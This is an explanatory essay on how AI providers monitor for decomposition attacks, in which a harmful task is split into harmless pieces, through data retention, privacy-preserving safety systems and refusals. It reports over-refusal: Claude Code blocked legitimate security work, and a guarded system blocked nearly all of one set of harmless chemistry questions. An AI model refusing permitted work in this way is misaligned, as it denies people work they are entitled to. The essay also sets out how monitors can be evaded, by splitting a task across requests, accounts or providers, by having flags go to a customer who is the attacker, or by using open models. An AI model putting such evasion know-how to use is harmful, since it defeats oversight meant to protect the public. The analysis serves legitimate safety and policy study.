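An agent's provider has more evidence if it also runs the agent's tools. Anthropic's *API and data retention* distinguishes tools that run in the customer's environment, such as the command-line tool, from hosted ones. The hosted code-execution tool keeps data from its containers (the isolated spaces where programs run) for up to 30 days. In principle, a monitor could inspect a program there after several harmless changes had combined into something harmful. If the customer instead copies each piece to a private computer, the provider has only the requests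 and answers.

Developers can go further by restricting how the work is done. Under Anthropic's cyber programme, a security firm can apply to serve clients through a managed service. The firm's staff use Claude and give the client only finished, reviewed work, so the client never prompts the model and cannot collect its raw answers. OpenAI accepts connections to its specialised GPT-6 Cyber model only from network addresses on an approved list, which makes a stolen password less useful.

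These controls work better for tasks done by agents than for factual questions, because a user can write down an answer without a hosted tool. They also burden companies whose code or data must stay on their own systems.

### Records that nobody kept

Without stored requests, a stateful monitor has nothing to compare a new request with. If the security office shreds every order as soon as a supplier accepts it, even a very clever clerk can't connect Ben's hall booking to his earlier orders.

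Many business customers want zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider does not store prompts or answers after responding. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing safety systems for these customers evaluate each interaction individually. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers for its zero-retention customers, but a harmless-looking piece of a prohibited task gets a low score, and several low scores do not show that the pieces belong to the same task.

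The table summarises the two companies' published rules. The API rules come from OpenAI's developer guide and from Anthropic's guide, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and Anthropic's *Covered Models*. The consumer rules come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

| Customer | Usual storage of prompts and answers | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm |
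| OpenAI API, zero retention | None in those logs | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse; flagged content from specific customers whom OpenAI has notified |
| Anthropic API, most capable models | At least 30 days | Up to 2 years if flagged |
| Anthropic API, zero retention | None | Up to 2 years if flagged |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Chats the user deletes leave storage within 30 days | Up to 2 years if flagged; up to 5 years without identifying details if the user allows training |

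Some OpenAI features store conversations until the customer deletes them. Anthropic's pages differ on data retention for its less capable models. One says Anthropic normally keeps API data for 30 days, while the newer developer guide says it does not keep conversation content by default.

The exceptions for flagged content add little protection against a split task, because they preserve only what a classifier has judged suspicious, and a well-made piece is not suspicious by itself. The 30-day period is also a limitation, because a technical project can last for months, and by the end the provider may have deleted the records of the early pieces.

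### Records the provider cannot read

Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule in June 2026 because some attacks become visible only across many requests. By November, the rule covered six models. In a risk report quoted by Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the company predicted that the rule would be unpopular with customers and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI did not, and in August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which lets automated systems compare related interactions while the customer holds either the records or the keys to decrypt them. OpenAI receives the type and severity of a risk but not the conversation.

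Two weeks later Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The announcement followed pushback from enterprises, according to Willing (2026) in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention. The usual real-time classifiers still check their requests, but Anthropic has no stored history to search.

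These designs should work well against stolen credentials and dishonest employees, because the customer wants to catch both. They work less well if the customer is the attacker. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that flags go to the customer, whose staff can investigate them without Anthropic's staff needing to review them. If Maria owned the company, the alert about her party would go to Maria. OpenAI's version at least sends OpenAI a signal it can act on.

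Neither announcement explains how a monitor would connect one piece in a bank's storage with another in a hospital's. Both companies mention attacks coordinated across accounts, but comparing accounts inside one organisation is easier than comparing records that separate organisations control. Such systems also have unsolved practical problems. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the difficulties.

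### Comparing notes between companies

When an attacker sends the pieces to different providers, even complete records at each provider contain only part of the attack. Providers could find the missing parts by sharing information, and Anthropic has already used information from other companies to link accounts that were copying Claude.

That worked because somebody had already noticed something wrong. Suppose one office gets Maria's orders for the cake and the hall, and an office in the next town gets her orders for the band and the cinema tickets. If the offices share only the names of customers they have caught, neither has a name to send. They would have to share ordinary orders from ordinary customers to find the plan.

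Sharing payment details or network addresses after a ban is a modest measure that could stop a known attacker from starting again with another provider. Sharing harmless conversations to find unknown attackers would expose customers' private business to a provider's competitors. It would also spread each company's mistakes, since a researcher wrongly flagged by one provider could lose access to several.

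### Privacy and exclusion

A system that reads across users' conversations is surveillance, even if software does the reading and the purpose is good. People tell chatbots about illnesses and legal disputes, and Anthropic's business customers told the company that they handle privileged legal material and drug-safety reports. Stored records can also leak, and both companies keep data longer when the law requires it.

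When classifiers flag harmless conversations by mistake, surveillance extends to innocent people. If classifiers flagged 0.05% of a million conversations a day and the provider kept each flagged conversation for two years, it would eventually hold 365,000 of them. If attacks are rare, nearly all of these would be harmless conversations, mostly from chemists, security researchers and students.

These measures also burden some users more than others. A large bank can negotiate zero retention or hold its own encryption keys, but neither company offers zero retention on its consumer chat plans. Daybreak rejects applicants under 18 and is unavailable in some regions. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed identity check or describe the checks behind it. After an error in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from some individual Daybreak Blue users and asked them to apply again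 without guaranteeing approval.

Defenders of monitoring can point out that providers can detect large patterns of misuse without having staff browse through conversations. Anthropic's Clio tool groups conversations by topic and gives analysts descriptions of the groups. C# Corner's *Safeguarding Claude* describes a related method that combines summaries of many interactions to reveal large-scale harms such as influence operations. These methods are less suited to detecting decomposition attacks, because a summary coarse enough to hide one person will usually also hide that person's requests.

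A provider can protect people better by limiting what it looks for and who may look. It could search across accounts only for pieces of a few very dangerous tasks, and delete everything else on schedule. For its most capable models, Anthropic allows human review only through a controlled process, with a small set of approved reviewers who cannot alter the log of every access. OpenAI lets customers of Private Safety Processing appeal by choosing which records to share. An appeal is most useful if the person learns what they are accused of, and many individual users do not.

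### Refusing more requests instead

A provider could avoid much of this surveillance by refusing more dual-use requests. Refusing based on the current request alone doesn't require stored records, an identity check or an agreement with a competitor. It also works on the first attempt, before a monitor has earlier requests to compare.

Security researchers have described how these restrictions also obstruct legitimate work. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes being blocked by Claude Code and gaining approval a few days after applying to Anthropic's programme. Claude Code also refused to help a writer for AppSec Santa (2026) analyse a malicious program that targets Claude Code itself. These are only two anecdotes, but they are consistent with the results in chemistry, where a guarded system blocked almost all of one set of harmless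 questions.

Anthropic has combined the two approaches. According to an earlier version of its help page, the safeguards block dual-use security work by default, and defenders can apply for an exception. This arrangement is easier to justify when few honest people need a capability, most of them can prove their profession, and misuse would cause severe harm. For ordinary programming or basic chemistry, the burden would outweigh the benefit because the provider would have to vet a large part of the public.

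### Attackers these measures miss

A verified insider may have permission to request the most sensitive pieces. Limiting the number of users, checking their backgrounds and keeping records make an insider who carries out an attack easier to find afterwards. But an approved security tester has a good explanation for nearly every request, so a monitor may have less reason to suspect the tester than a stranger who asks the same thing.

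Attackers can still divide the work between companies or run an open model on their own computers. Identity checks, prices and retention rules apply only to the pieces that still require a guarded model, and open models are only a few months behind guarded ones.
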